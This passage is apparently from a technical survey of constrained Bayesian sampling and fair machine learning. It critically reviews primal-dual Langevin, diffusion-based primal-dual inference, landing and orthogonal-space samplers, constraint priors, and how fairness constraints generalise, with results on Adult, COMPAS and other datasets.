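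These results appear only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. Liu and colleagues also tuned every method to minimise the constraint loss. This works for comparing how strictly the methods can enforce the constraint, but it gives little evidence about which method a developer could use without tuning.

### One chain and one draw per update

In their 2024 paper on sampling, Chamon and colleagues object that the multiplier update above needs the exact average of $g$ at every step. A finite set of particles only gives an estimate, and the earlier proofs don't account for the error. They add that the number of samples needed for a good estimate may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. This seems too pessimistic, because the exponential growth applies to approximating a whole distribution. If $g$ has bounded variance, the error in estimating its average from $n$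 independent samples shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension. The amount of computation is a better objection, since 100 particles require 100 gradient computations for each update of the multiplier.

Their algorithm, primal-dual Langevin Monte Carlo, uses one chain and treats the latest draw as if it were the average:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \gamma\big(\nabla f(\theta_k) + \lambda_k \nabla g(\theta_k)\big) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,\beta_k, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(g(\theta_k) - \epsilon)\big).$$

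In the Gaussian example with $\eta = 0.01$, a draw of 0.3 raises the multiplier by 0.007 and a draw of 1.8 lowers it by 0.008. Each update is a poor estimate, but the multiplier sums thousands of them, so averaging over time replaces averaging over particles. If there are several constraints, each has its own multiplier. For an equality constraint, the update omits the maximum with zero, so the multiplier can be negative.

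Such a noisy multiplier can still lead to the right distribution. If the average in the Gaussian example must equal 1 exactly, the small-step version of the algorithm has an exact solution, in which the draws have the correct mean of 1 and variance of 1 in the long run. The multiplier averages 1 but keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 1 when the step sizes are equal and 0.1 when $\eta$ is a hundred times smaller than $\gamma$. Anyone interpreting a multiplier should therefore average it over many steps. In more complicated problems, the noise also biases the draws somewhat.

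Chamon and colleagues tested whether averaging several draws before each update helps. Larger batches brought no benefit on a truncated Gaussian or the Adult dataset, and they required more computation.

### What the convergence theorems require

The first theorem covers convex problems. It assumes that $f$ and $g$ are convex, that any equality constraints are linear, and that the strictness condition for strong duality holds. The gradients and constraint values must also have bounded mean squares along the run. Let $\mu_k$ be the distribution of the $k$-th draw and $\mu^*$ the constrained optimum. With the same step size $\eta$ for both updates,

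$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(\mu_k\,\|\,\mu^*) \;\le\; 3\eta G^2 + \frac{R_0^2}{\eta K} + \eta G^2\,\overline{\lambda^2} .$$

Here $G^2$ bounds the mean squares, $R_0$ depends on how far the run starts from the solution, and $\overline{\lambda^2}$ is the average squared size of the multipliers. The middle term vanishes as the run gets longer, but the other two remain unless the step size shrinks. If the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the multipliers stay bounded, a weighted average of the divergences falls like $(\log K)/\sqrt{K}$. Increasing the run from 10,000 to a million steps reduces the bound by a factor of about 7.

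Chamon and colleagues prove that some sequence of step sizes keeps the multipliers bounded, but the proof doesn't give a usable formula for it. The practical alternative is to cap the multipliers at a value known to exceed their correct values.

A small divergence also gives only a weak guarantee about the requirement. If the average divergence is 0.005, the average of a quantity between −1 and 1 is certain to be within 0.1 of its correct value. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a divergence of 0.00005. The earlier bound on the average violation, $\lambda_K/(\eta K)$ after $K$ updates with a fixed step, is often tighter. It holds even if the chain has not explored the whole target, so a satisfied constraint is not evidence that the draws come from the right distribution.

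The second theorem replaces the convexity assumption with a log-Sobolev inequality, which allows targets with several peaks. It covers only inequality constraints and requires smooth $f$ and $g$. It also applies to a different algorithm, which restarts the sampler for each value of the multiplier, takes many Langevin steps, and uses the last draw to update the multiplier.

The number of steps needed depends on the log-Sobolev constant $\sigma$, which is small when the chain converges slowly. If $f$ curves upwards at least as strongly as $\theta^2/2$ in every direction and $g$ lies between −1 and 1, then $\sigma$ is at least $e^{-2\lambda}$. For a multiplier of $\lambda = 5$, this bound is 0.000045. The required number of steps grows roughly like $1/\sigma^2$, so if $\sigma$ were that small, the guarantee would require about 500 million times as many steps as with $\sigma = 1$. This is a worst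 case, and real chains may need far fewer steps, but a strict requirement can make the theorem's step count impractically large.

Neither theorem covers the Adult experiment. The first does not apply because the difference between two groups' average probabilities is not a convex function of the parameters, and the second does not cover the single-chain algorithm that Chamon and colleagues ran.

### The constrained Adult model

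In that experiment, each gender's average probability may be at most one percentage point below the overall average, and the chain used a step size of 0.0001 for the parameters and 0.005 for the multipliers. On the test data, Chamon and colleagues report:

| | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, men (%) | 26.2 | 18.1 |
| Positive predictions, women (%) | 5 | 15.1 |
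| Positive predictions, everyone (%) | 19.1 | 17.1 |
| Accuracy (%) | 84 | 82 |

The gap between men and women shrinks from 21.2 points to 3. The women's rate rises from 19% of the men's rate to 83%, just above the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. Accuracy falls by two points, which is a modest loss for this improvement.

But the constrained model does not meet the stated tolerance on these figures. The women's rate is 15.1%, which is 2 points below the overall rate of 17.1%, and the tolerance allows a gap of only 1 point. Chamon and colleagues do not comment on this.

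Several things could explain this. They appear to have imposed the constraint on the training data, and chance differences between the training and test sets could account for roughly half a point. The chain may also have needed to run longer. If it ran for 20,000 steps, as in the tests of batch size, then with a final multiplier of 160 the average violation over the whole run could be as high as $160/(0.005 \times 20{,}000) = 1.6$ points, so keeping the early draws would worsen the violation.

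The table may also show a different quantity from the one in the constraint. A logistic regression with an intercept and a gender column fits the training data best when its average probability for each gender equals that gender's actual rate. The actual rates in the test data are 30.6% and 10.9%, so the unconstrained averages should be close to those, but the table's unconstrained figures are well below them, at 26.2% and 5%. The table therefore probably reports the shares of people whose predicted probability exceeds 50%. If so, it does not show whether the constraint on average probabilities held.

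### What the multipliers reveal

The multipliers for men and women were 0 and about 160, so the men's constraint had no effect on the solution. The men's rate still fell by 8.1 points because the women's constraint compares the women's rate with the overall average, which falls when the men's rate does. Among 1,000 people, two-thirds of them men, the constrained model makes about 34 more positive predictions for women and 54 fewer for men. If a positive prediction led to a loan, the constraint would have equalised the rates more by refusing loans to men than by approving them for women.

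Chamon and colleagues found that the constrained posterior shifts the coefficient for gender and also those for age, holding a bachelor's degree and clerical work, which are correlated with gender.

The meaning of the multiplier of 160 depends on the units of the violation. The earlier estimate, that tightening the women's tolerance by one percentage point raises the divergence by at least 1.6, treats the violation as a fraction. If the violation is in percentage points, the increase is at least 160. The published step size suggests percentage points. As a fraction, the largest violation implied by the table is 0.131, which would add less than 0.001 to the multiplier per step, so the multiplier would reach only about 13 after 20,000 steps. An increase of 160 is also plausible because a posterior based on 32,561 people is very concentrated, so any noticeable change in the predictions moves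 it far from the original.

Either way, the women's multiplier identifies the constraint that conflicts with the data. Chamon and colleagues concluded from its size that small changes in the tolerance would matter, and a second run with a tolerance of 3 points gave a noticeably different distribution.

With equality constraints, the sign of the multiplier is also informative. In the stock-market example, the signs for Nvidia and Eli Lilly showed that the required 20% increases pulled the distribution away from the reference. The opposite sign for Johnson & Johnson showed that a larger increase would have brought the distribution closer. When only Nvidia and Eli Lilly were constrained, Johnson & Johnson's mean return rose from 0.02 to 0.03, which is more than 20%.

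### A test with a known answer

Adult has no known correct answer to compare with, but the Gaussian restricted to values between 1 and 3 does. Chamon and colleagues set the limit on its average violation at 0.005 instead of zero, so that a distribution could satisfy it with room to spare, as the theorem requires. They compared their sampler with projected and mirror sampling, which act on each draw. Each method ran for 5 million steps, and they kept the second half:

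| | Mean |
|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.510 |
| Primal-dual Langevin | 1.508 |
| Projected Langevin | 1.488 |
| Mirror Langevin | 1.470 |

The primal-dual sampler has the most accurate mean even though 2% of its draws lie outside the permitted range. The other two place between 1.5 and 3 times too many draws near the boundaries. (A table in the paper's appendix swaps the figures for the primal-dual and projected samplers. The values above are probably the right way round, because draws piled up at 1 must lower the projected sampler's mean.)

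The advantage over mirror sampling did not hold in a harder case, a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at (2, 2) and restricted to the unit disc around the origin. About 1% of the unrestricted Gaussian's draws land in the disc, and the restricted distribution has mean (0.368, 0.368). The mirror sampler's mean was off by about 0.08, the primal-dual sampler's by 0.11 and the projected sampler's by 0.34. The projected sampler put almost 25% of its draws in a thin ring at the disc's edge that should contain 0.14%. The primal-dual sampler left 1.8% of its draws outside the disc.

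These tests suggest that an average constraint can replace a restriction on every draw when a small share of violations is acceptable. They don't show that it is the best method for this purpose. The primal-dual sampler is mainly useful for limits on averages, which projections and mirror maps cannot express.

### Updating the multiplier during denoising

A Langevin chain moves in small local steps, so it can take a long time to cross between separate peaks of a distribution. It also has to start again for every new problem. Hadou and colleagues avoid both difficulties by moving the multiplier update into a diffusion model.

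A diffusion model generates a sample by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in a fixed number of steps $T$. At each step a neural network estimates the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy sample rises fastest. In primal-dual inference, the network $s$ also receives the current multiplier as an input. A batch of samples shares this multiplier, and each step updates both:

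$$x_{t+1} = \frac{x_t + b_t\, s(x_t,t,\lambda_t)}{\sqrt{1-b_t}} + \sqrt{b_t}\,\beta_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\Big(0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,\big(\text{average of } g(\hat y_t) - \epsilon\big)\Big).$$

The number $b_t$ sets how much noise the step removes. Because $x_t$ is still noisy, evaluating the constraint on it directly would be misleading. The method uses an estimate of the finished sample instead,

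$$\hat y_t = \frac{x_t + \sigma_t^2\, s(x_t,t,\lambda_t)}{a_t},$$

where the noisy sample consists of $a_t$ times the clean one plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$. This expression, known as Tweedie's formula, gives the average of all the clean samples that could have led to $x_t$. It reuses the score that the denoising step needs anyway, so updating the multiplier adds only the evaluation of the constraints.

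The estimate is biased when the constraint is not linear. Suppose a noisy sample is equally likely to end up at 0 or 2. The formula gives their mean, 1, so for $g(x) = x^2$ the estimated constraint value is 1, although the true average is 2. Such errors are largest in the early steps, when almost any outcome is still possible.

Hadou and colleagues prove that early errors matter little for the final multiplier. Each step multiplies the influence of past errors by a factor $r$ below 1. With $r = 0.95$, for example, an error made 50 steps before the end keeps about 8% of its influence. The early samples are also mostly noise, so a wrong multiplier barely affects them. The final multiplier is near the right one, within a distance that depends on the step size and the errors in the later steps.

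A second theorem compares the generated samples with those of an ideal diffusion sampler that uses the right multiplier from the start. The KL divergence between the two falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$ down to a floor set by the errors of the Tweedie estimates, the reverse process and the network. Both theorems assume that no constraint is redundant and that the network is accurate at every multiplier the run may reach, which is hard to check. They also omit some of the clipping the implementation uses to keep samples in a permitted range.

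Training the network is unusual because there are no examples from the constrained distribution. However, the objective and constraints are known formulas, so one can calculate the relative probability of any two candidates. For each noisy sample, the training procedure draws Gaussian guesses at the clean version, weights them by their relative probabilities and derives the score from the weighted guesses. It does this for the multipliers that arise in trial runs and for others nearby. One can also use these score estimates directly during sampling, without training a network.

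### Multipliers set during training

Earlier constrained diffusion models, such as those of Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), search for the multiplier during training. Hadou and colleagues describe this approach as alternating between updating the multiplier and training the score network, then freezing the sampler. Training the network to convergence after every update takes a lot of compute. Training it only briefly leaves it fitting a blend of the targets for many past multipliers instead of the target for the latest one. Once training ends, the sampler cannot adjust if its outputs violate a constraint or someone changes the constraint level.

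To test the difference, they trained a diffusion model in this way for the wireless problem, requiring an average data rate of 0.6 per user. Some of its checkpoints had multipliers close to those of primal-dual inference but still served the worst-off users less well. The dual-trained model became competitive only after they froze its multiplier and kept training the network, which took more than ten times as many outer training iterations in total.

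Conditioning on the multiplier also helped when the required rate changed after training. The network takes only the multiplier as input, not the required rate, so a new requirement leads to a different sequence of multipliers. Primal-dual inference lost less feasibility than dual training as the requirement moved away from 0.6. It should keep working only while the new multipliers stay near the range used in training.

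When Hadou and colleagues froze their sampler's multiplier at its final value, or at its average over the run, the total violation increased. In theory, freezing the right multiplier with an accurate network should produce the constrained optimum, so either the multipliers were not quite right or the network was not accurate enough. Hadou and colleagues suggest that the changing multiplier produces something like a mixture of tilted distributions, which happens to meet the constraints better. Letting the multiplier change therefore reduces the violation, but the resulting distribution need not be the one closest to the reference.

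### Results on wireless networks and portfolios

For the wireless problem, Hadou and colleagues report these averages over simulated networks:

| Method | Mean rate | Requirements met (%) | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 85.6 | 8.43 |
| Primal-dual inference | 2.80 | 95.5 | 1.25 |
| Primal-dual inference without a network | 2.84 | 95.5 | 1.71 |
| Primal-dual Langevin | 2.64 | 96.2 | 1.36 |
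| Projected diffusion | 2.59 | 91.9 | 3.61 |
| Diffusion guided by a penalty | 2.73 | 90.8 | 3.96 |
| Diffusion trained on expert solutions | 2.48 | 99.3 | 0.14 |

Primal-dual inference reaches a mean rate about 6% higher than primal-dual Langevin sampling and meets about the same share of the requirements. Nine of the 200 users still fall short of their requirements on average, so the constraints are enforced less strictly than the formulation suggests. The model trained on expert solutions comes closest to meeting every user's requirement but has the lowest mean rate. An operator obliged to serve every user might well prefer it.

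They also sampled from a mixture of 12 Gaussian peaks in 30 dimensions with 10 average constraints, a target on which a Langevin chain should mix slowly. Primal-dual inference, primal-dual Langevin and projected diffusion all met the constraints, but primal-dual inference achieved the best objective value and covered the peaks best. This is the most direct evidence for the claim that denoising avoids slow mixing.

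The hardest test has 521 constraints on portfolios of 500 assets, covering each asset's contribution to risk, the exposure to each sector and diversification. Primal-dual inference earned a mean return of 0.154 with the network and 0.177 without it, compared with 0.133 for primal-dual Langevin and 0.199 for the unconstrained sampler. No sampler met every constraint. Primal-dual inference violated the diversification requirement on average without the network, and met it with the network but fell further below the minimum exposure for some sectors. Splitting the money equally earned 0.221, more than any sampler, but violated the diversification constraint by a wide margin.

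In the portfolio experiment, primal-dual inference took 29 seconds per problem without the network and 38 seconds with it, not counting training, while primal-dual Langevin took 0.9 seconds. Avoiding a slow chain therefore did not save time here. The extra computation produced a higher return, but a developer whose chain already mixes well has less reason to use it. Hadou and colleagues add that, for each problem, their method requires tuning both the multipliers used at the start of training and the weight that keeps the distribution spread out.

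## Sampling only models that meet the constraint

In the truncated Gaussian test, 2% of the draws from Chamon and colleagues' primal-dual sampler fell outside the permitted range. A bank that draws one model and uses it for a year may find 2% too high and need every model the sampler can return to comply. This is hard to guarantee because the permitted set consists of all the network weights that produce a certain behaviour, and nobody can write that set down directly.

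### Rejection, projection and mirror maps

The simplest approach is to draw models from the reference distribution and discard those that violate the requirement. The remaining models have exactly the right distribution. But if a model must meet 20 independent requirements and half of all models meet each one, only about one draw in a million is kept. No draws are kept if the fairness gap must be exactly zero.

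Projection replaces a violating draw with the nearest compliant one. This is trivial for an interval, but finding the nearest compliant weights for a neural network is a non-convex optimisation problem, and the sampler has to solve one at every step, usually with several rounds of Newton's method. Even an easy projection can give the wrong distribution. *Learning Rate Free Sampling in Constrained Domains* reports that both projected methods failed to converge to the target in tests on lists of probabilities that sum to one, which form a simple convex set.

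Mirror maps change the coordinates so that violations become impossible. For example, to sample a positive number $\theta$, one can sample $y = \ln\theta$ freely and return $e^y$. The theory requires a convex permitted set and a known invertible map, but sets defined by a network's behaviour are rarely convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every prediction unchanged, so both versions of a fair network are fair. Convexity would require the network with their averaged weights to be fair too, but in that network the two units are identical, and its predictions are different and may be unfair.

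### One motion towards the surface and one along it

The orthogonal-space method of Zhang and colleagues needs only the constraint's value and derivatives at the current point. It handles a single equality, $g(\theta) = 0$, whose solutions usually form a surface in parameter space. The gradient $\nabla g$ points directly away from this surface or towards it, so the method splits each step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it.

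The motion towards the surface is

$$-\,\psi(g)\,\frac{\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}, \qquad \psi(g) = \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,|g|^{p}, \quad 1 < p \le 2 .$$

It lowers $g$ where $g$ is positive, raises it where $g$ is negative, and vanishes on the surface. The rate $\alpha$ sets the speed. The motion along the surface is an ordinary Langevin step from which the matrix

$$D = I - \frac{\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

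removes everything parallel to $\nabla g$, including that part of the noise.

For example, a model might have two parameters with a standard Gaussian reference, and the permitted set might be the unit circle, so that $g = \theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 - 1$. At the point (1.2, 0), $g$ is 0.44 and its gradient is (2.4, 0). With $\alpha = 100$, $p = 2$ and a step size of 0.01, the first motion moves the point inwards by 0.081. The noise changes only the second coordinate, typically by 0.14 in either direction.

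A straight step along the tangent moves off a curved surface. For example, a step of 0.14 along the tangent from (1, 0) on the unit circle ends at a radius of 1.01. The method therefore adds a correction calculated from the second derivatives of $g$. Here the correction moves the first coordinate to 0.99 and brings the radius back to almost exactly 1.

The chain can start anywhere, whereas many earlier samplers for surfaces need a starting point that already meets the constraint. In a two-dimensional test with a known answer, the Langevin version converged in about 4,000 steps and the Stein version in 2,000, while two projection-based samplers had not fully converged after 5,000. On Adult, Zhang and colleagues sampled Bayesian networks whose approval gap stayed close to zero on both training and test data, while standard samplers left a large gap. They report these results only as curves.

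They also applied the method to the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, requiring zero training loss to prevent a badly chosen prior from spoiling the fit. The test error was 4.46%, against 15.00% for ordinary Langevin sampling. Langevin sampling with a "tempered" posterior, which reduces the noise, reached 4.73% without the constraint, so most of the gain does not depend on it. A classifier's usual training loss is never exactly zero, so no model meets the constraint and the chain can only approach it.

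The convergence proof assumes infinitely small steps. With real steps the draws lie near the surface but not exactly on it.

### Landing on several constraints at once

Fairness often involves several equations, and safety limits are usually inequalities. The landing method of Jeon, Muehlebach and Tao, in *Fast Non-Log-Concave Sampling under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints with Landing*, extends the same split to any number of both. At each step it collects the values of all the equality constraints, and of the inequalities that the current point violates or only just meets, into a list $J$. The motion towards the permitted set is

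$$-\,\alpha\,\nabla J^{\top} G^{-1} J, \qquad G = \nabla J\,\nabla J^{\top} .$$

The matrix $G$ describes how the constraints overlap. For instance, closing the gap in true positive rates may widen the gap in false positive rates. Inverting $G$ gives the shortest move that reduces both gaps at the same rate. With three constraints, $G$ is at most a 3 × 3 matrix, however large the network. The sampler drops inequalities from the list when the point satisfies them with some margin, so it can move freely inside the permitted set.

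In continuous time, every equality violation shrinks as $e^{-\alpha t}$. With $\alpha = 1$, a gap of 0.1 falls to 0.01 after 2.3 units of time, compared with 90 units for the orthogonal-space method with $p = 2$. For inequalities, the method targets a value $\varepsilon$ inside the limit, so the chain reaches the permitted set in finite time instead of only approaching it.

A larger $\alpha$ enforces the constraints more tightly until the steps become unstable. On a two-dimensional test, the average equality violation was 0.68 with $\alpha = 1$, 0.017 with $\alpha = 100$ and 0.004 with $\alpha = 500$. With $\alpha = 5{,}000$ the sampler broke down. Each step of size $\gamma$ multiplies the violation by about $1 - \alpha\gamma$, so the violation grows once $\alpha\gamma$ exceeds 2. Jeon and colleagues list a step size of 0.0005 for these tests, so $\alpha = 5{,}000$ gives a factor of −1.5.

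The two methods also have different target distributions. The landing target weights each point of the surface by the reference density alone, so unlike the orthogonal-space target, it does not depend on how the requirement is written. It can still change with how one measures area on the surface, for example if age is recorded in months instead of years.

Jeon and colleagues prove exponential convergence to their target in continuous time when the permitted set is smooth and bounded. Their neural-network experiment falls outside this theorem. It uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, so the permitted set may not be smooth. The set is also unbounded, because doubling the weights and biases feeding into a ReLU unit and halving the weights leading out of it changes no predictions, and this can be repeated indefinitely.

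### The credit experiment

That experiment uses the German Credit dataset of loan applicants and a network with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. Two equality constraints impose equalised odds on the average predicted probabilities for men and women. An inequality constraint imposes monotonicity, meaning that the prediction should not fall as the loan's duration, its amount or the number of existing credits rises, and should not rise with age.

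The monotonicity requirement is loose because it allows the log-odds to move in the wrong direction by up to 1 per unit of the feature, which changes the odds by a factor of up to 2.7.

For the network with 9,986 parameters, Jeon and colleagues report:

| Sampler | Test loss | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, without curvature correction | 0.524 | 70 |
| Landing, with estimated correction | 0.505 | 205 |
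| Constrained Langevin | 0.564 | 1,194 |
| Constrained Hamiltonian | 0.599 | 561 |
| Constrained hybrid Monte Carlo | 0.606 | 82 |

The last three samplers project every step. At step sizes that worked without constraints, projection failed for the first two of these and the third rejected more than 95% of its moves, so all three needed much smaller steps.

The landing sampler has the lowest test loss but meets the constraints less closely. Its average violation was below 0.005, or half a percentage point, for the equalities and below 0.15 for the inequality. The projection samplers averaged below 0.0008 for the equalities and never violated the inequality. Landing's looser compliance may explain some of the difference in test loss. The claim that landing is orders of magnitude faster holds at best against constrained Langevin, which took 17 times as long. Hybrid Monte Carlo took 12 seconds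 longer than the faster landing version and far less time than the slower one.

The bigger problem is that the runs were too short. Each chain took 200 steps, and at the landing sampler's step size of 0.0005 the noise moves a weight by only about 0.45 in that time, while the prior's standard deviation is about 32. The chains therefore cannot have explored the posterior. The experiment shows that landing can keep a network close to satisfying a set of fairness equations while it fits the data, but not that the draws represent the remaining uncertainty.

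Jeon and colleagues also ran networks with up to 100,002 parameters and got similar losses and times. They enlarged the network by encoding the categories in more input columns, most of which are probably zero for almost every applicant, so these runs may not be much harder. Adding equality constraints is a harder test. On an artificial problem in 100 dimensions, the landing sampler's estimates moved further from those of the projection samplers as the number of equalities rose from 10 to 60.

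### How many draws end up outside

In *Functional Gradient Flows for Constrained Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) counted violations to test whether a constraint on the average produces more of them than a constraint on every draw. Their method moves particles without noise. A particle outside the permitted set travels inwards at constant speed, against the gradient of $g$. Inside the set, a small neural network learns the direction that brings the particles' distribution closer to the target. The theory requires that this direction never points outwards at the boundary, so that particles cannot escape.

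The boundary also adds a term to the network's training objective. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimate this term from the particles in a thin band along the boundary. Without it, sampling failed in most of their two-dimensional tests.

The comparison used the monotonicity task on COMPAS, with 200 particles. At the strictest level, a model complies if its predictions move in the wrong direction by at most 0.005 on average over the data. The two methods of Liu and colleagues apply this limit to the average over all particles, while the other two methods apply it to each particle. One of those other two is mollified interaction energy descent (MIED), in which particles repel each other while regions of high probability attract them.

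| Method | Limit applies to | Outside, 50 hidden units (%) | Outside, 100 hidden units (%) | Accuracy, 100 hidden units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual Stein | average | 0 | 24 | 61.8 |
| Constraint-controlled Stein | average | 0 | 0 | 63.8 |
| MIED | each particle | 6 | 0 | 57.1 |
| Functional gradient flow | each particle | 0 | 0 | 65.3 |

The constraint-controlled method kept every particle inside the constraint, although its formulation does not require this. MIED is meant to constrain each particle, but 6% of its particles fell outside on the smaller network. So the type of constraint did not predict the number of violations very well here. The 24% is a clear reason for caution about average constraints, but it does not reflect the size of the violations, so a model at 0.0051 counts the same as one at 0.05.

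On a larger prediction task with 13,903 parameters per particle, none of the four methods had any particles that violated the limit. But 200 particles are too few to detect rare violations reliably. If 1% of a distribution's models violate the limit, 200 independent draws will include none of them about 13% of the time.

There is some evidence that constraining each particle need not reduce accuracy. *Learning Rate Free Sampling in Constrained Domains* limits the squared covariance of each of 50 networks in its experiment on Adult. A version of MIED that needs no step size achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and the approval gap than the methods of Liu and colleagues, which constrain the average, though the paper reports these results only as a curve.

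### Putting the requirement into the prior

A Bayesian can also encode the requirement as prior knowledge, by multiplying the prior by a factor that is small for models that violate the requirement, and then use any standard sampler. One such factor is $e^{-k v(\theta)^2/2}$, where $v$ is the size of the violation and $k$ is the strength of the prior. For an equality constraint $g(\theta) = 0$, Zhang and colleagues interpret this factor as the likelihood of reading zero when measuring $g$ with Gaussian noise of variance $1/k$.

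As with tilting, the factor adds the term $\tfrac{k}{2}v(\theta)^2$ to the training loss inside the posterior. A prior of finite strength is therefore the Bayesian form of a fixed penalty, and it still gives some probability to every violating model that the original prior allowed.

How much probability depends on $k$. For a standard Gaussian reference and the requirement that every draw be at least 1, the violation is $v = 1 - \theta$ below 1 and zero above it, which gives:

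| Strength $k$ | Draws below 1 (%) | Largest stable Langevin step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.000002 |

As the strength grows, the distribution slowly approaches the reference distribution cut off at 1. Reducing the share of violations tenfold takes a prior about a hundred times as strong. The penalty then curves so steeply that the sampler needs steps about a hundred times smaller, which also slows its movement in every other direction. Sampling with a series of increasing strengths can approach the limit, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this usually takes much more computation than their single run. Their method avoids the problem because it removes the noise that would push the chain off the surface.

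Like the fixed weight in the two-model example, a prior loses influence as data accumulate. Suppose a parameter should equal 1, and a prior of strength 100 expresses this requirement. Without the prior, $n$ observations would give a Gaussian posterior centred on 0 with variance $1/n$. With it, the posterior mean is $100/(n+100)$, which is 0.99 for one observation, 0.5 for a hundred and 0.01 for ten thousand. Evidence should be able to overturn a belief, but a legal limit on the approval gap should not weaken because the bank has collected more data.

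### When each output must comply

The same samplers also work for drawing outputs instead of models. Jeon and colleagues sampled shapes of a molecular chain with fixed bond lengths and angles, in which no two atoms could come too close. A chain of 30 atoms has 57 equality constraints and 406 inequality constraints. The landing sampler without the curvature correction took 704 seconds, compared with 1,116 for hybrid Monte Carlo and 52,220 for constrained Langevin. None of its shapes had atoms too close together. Its average equality violation was below 0.007, compared with below 0.0001 for the projection samplers.

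These sampling runs were probably too short as well. The projection samplers put the chain's average squared radius at about 49.95, close to the value of about 50.0 for a fully stretched zigzag chain with the same bonds and angles. Yet the forces in the model are weak enough for the chain to fold. The samplers apparently hardly moved from a stretched starting shape, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are accurate.

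In wireless tests by Hadou and colleagues, a diffusion model with built-in projections still produced some draws that broke the constraints. For generated outputs, though, rejection is often practical. If 80% of a planner's proposed robot paths are safe, checking each finished path and drawing again after a failure takes 1.25 attempts on average. Every path the robot follows has then passed the check, and the accepted paths keep their original relative probabilities. The guarantee covers only what is checked, so a path that is clear of obstacles at 50 checked moments can still hit one in between.

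## Whether a constraint met in training holds on new data

A lending model's approval gap depends on people who have not applied yet, so nobody can check it in advance the way an engineer can check a robot's path before the robot follows it.

Suppose a bank limits its model's gap to 5 percentage points, but the gap is 6 points on the training data, 9 among everyone who currently applies, and 13 among those who apply a year later. The final gap exceeds the limit by 8 points. One point is solver error, meaning the training algorithm or sampler stopped before it met the limit. Another 3 points come from using a sample in place of the population, and the last 4 come from a change in the population.

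Solver error is the easiest of the three to detect because the developer can measure the gap on the training data, whereas the other two concern people the developer has no data on.

### Learning under constraints

Chamon and colleagues define learning under constraints by extending probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Given enough examples, a PAC algorithm comes as close as one likes to the best possible loss, with a probability as high as one likes. Their definition also requires the model to come as close as one likes to meeting every constraint. It allows a fixed shortfall in the loss that more data would not remove, but no such shortfall in meeting the constraints. They give the constraints priority because an unfair classifier, however accurate, has no practical use where fairness is required.

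They then prove that the dual problem can lead to such a model. With high probability, at least one of the models that minimise the penalised loss at the best multipliers satisfies

$$g_i(\theta) \le \epsilon_i + \zeta_i$$

for every constraint. Here $\zeta_i$ is the sampling error for that constraint, as in the bound on the duality gap. Unlike that bound, this one does not grow with the multipliers. But it covers only one of the minimisers, and training may return another, as when the lender's models A and C tie.

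The error $\zeta_i$ has to cover every model in the class because training searches through them for one that looks good on the sample. For a single classifier chosen in advance, 10,000 examples determine the approval rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. For all linear classifiers with 62 parameters, a formula that Chamon and colleagues quote gives an error of 25 percentage points. This is a worst case, and actual errors are usually much smaller, but they are not guaranteed to be.

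Chamon and colleagues object to fixed penalties because classical learning theory covers only the penalised total, which can stay the same while its parts change. With a weight of 1, for example, an error rate of 10% and a gap of 5 points give the same total as an error rate of 6% and a gap of 9 points. But the bound $\zeta_i$ also holds for models trained with a penalty, so it gives constraints no advantage on new data.

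### Setting the multipliers on a second dataset

In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues reduce the sampling error by splitting the data. They train the model on one half, with the current multipliers as penalty weights, and update the multipliers using the violations on the other half. Developers already choose settings such as step sizes on separate data for the same reason.

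This helps because the second half affects the model only through the multipliers. If there is one constraint and its multiplier can take 100 values, the first half of the data determines 100 candidate models, one for each value, before anyone looks at the second half. If the second half has 10,000 examples, then with 95% confidence all 100 measured approval rates are within 2.0 percentage points of the population rates. This margin is the same whether each model has 62 parameters or a billion. More constraints mean more combinations of multipliers, but the error grows only in rough proportion to the square root of the number of constraints.

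The proofs assume either a training procedure that always gets close to the minimum or strongly convex losses. They also apply only to a random mixture of models. The experiments use simpler algorithms without guarantees. Cotter and colleagues compared the split with a baseline that uses all the data for both purposes. For one of their two practical algorithms, the average results on test data over 100 runs were:

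| Dataset | Largest violation, one dataset (points) | Largest violation, two datasets (points) | Error, one dataset (%) | Error, two datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.5 | 15.6 | 16.9 |
| COMPAS | 3.8 | 0.4 | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| Communities and Crime | 2.2 | −0.8 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Business records | 7.3 | 7.2 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

On the Adult dataset, the constraints require the rate of positive predictions for each of four groups (women, men, Black people and White people) to be at least 80% of the overall rate. Splitting the data more than halved the violation on the first three datasets.

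Using a second dataset made no difference on the business records, where the task is to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The violation was already 4.0 points on the data used to set the multipliers, so much of the problem was solver error, which a second dataset cannot fix.

The split raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 points on the other three datasets, probably because the model had only half as many examples to learn from. On COMPAS, training error fell from 21.6% to 15.4% while test error rose, as one would expect if the network were overfitting a smaller sample. The experiments deliberately used networks larger than these tasks need, so that they would overfit. A developer with plenty of data or a simpler model should lose less accuracy, but would also gain less from the split.

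### Testing the finished model

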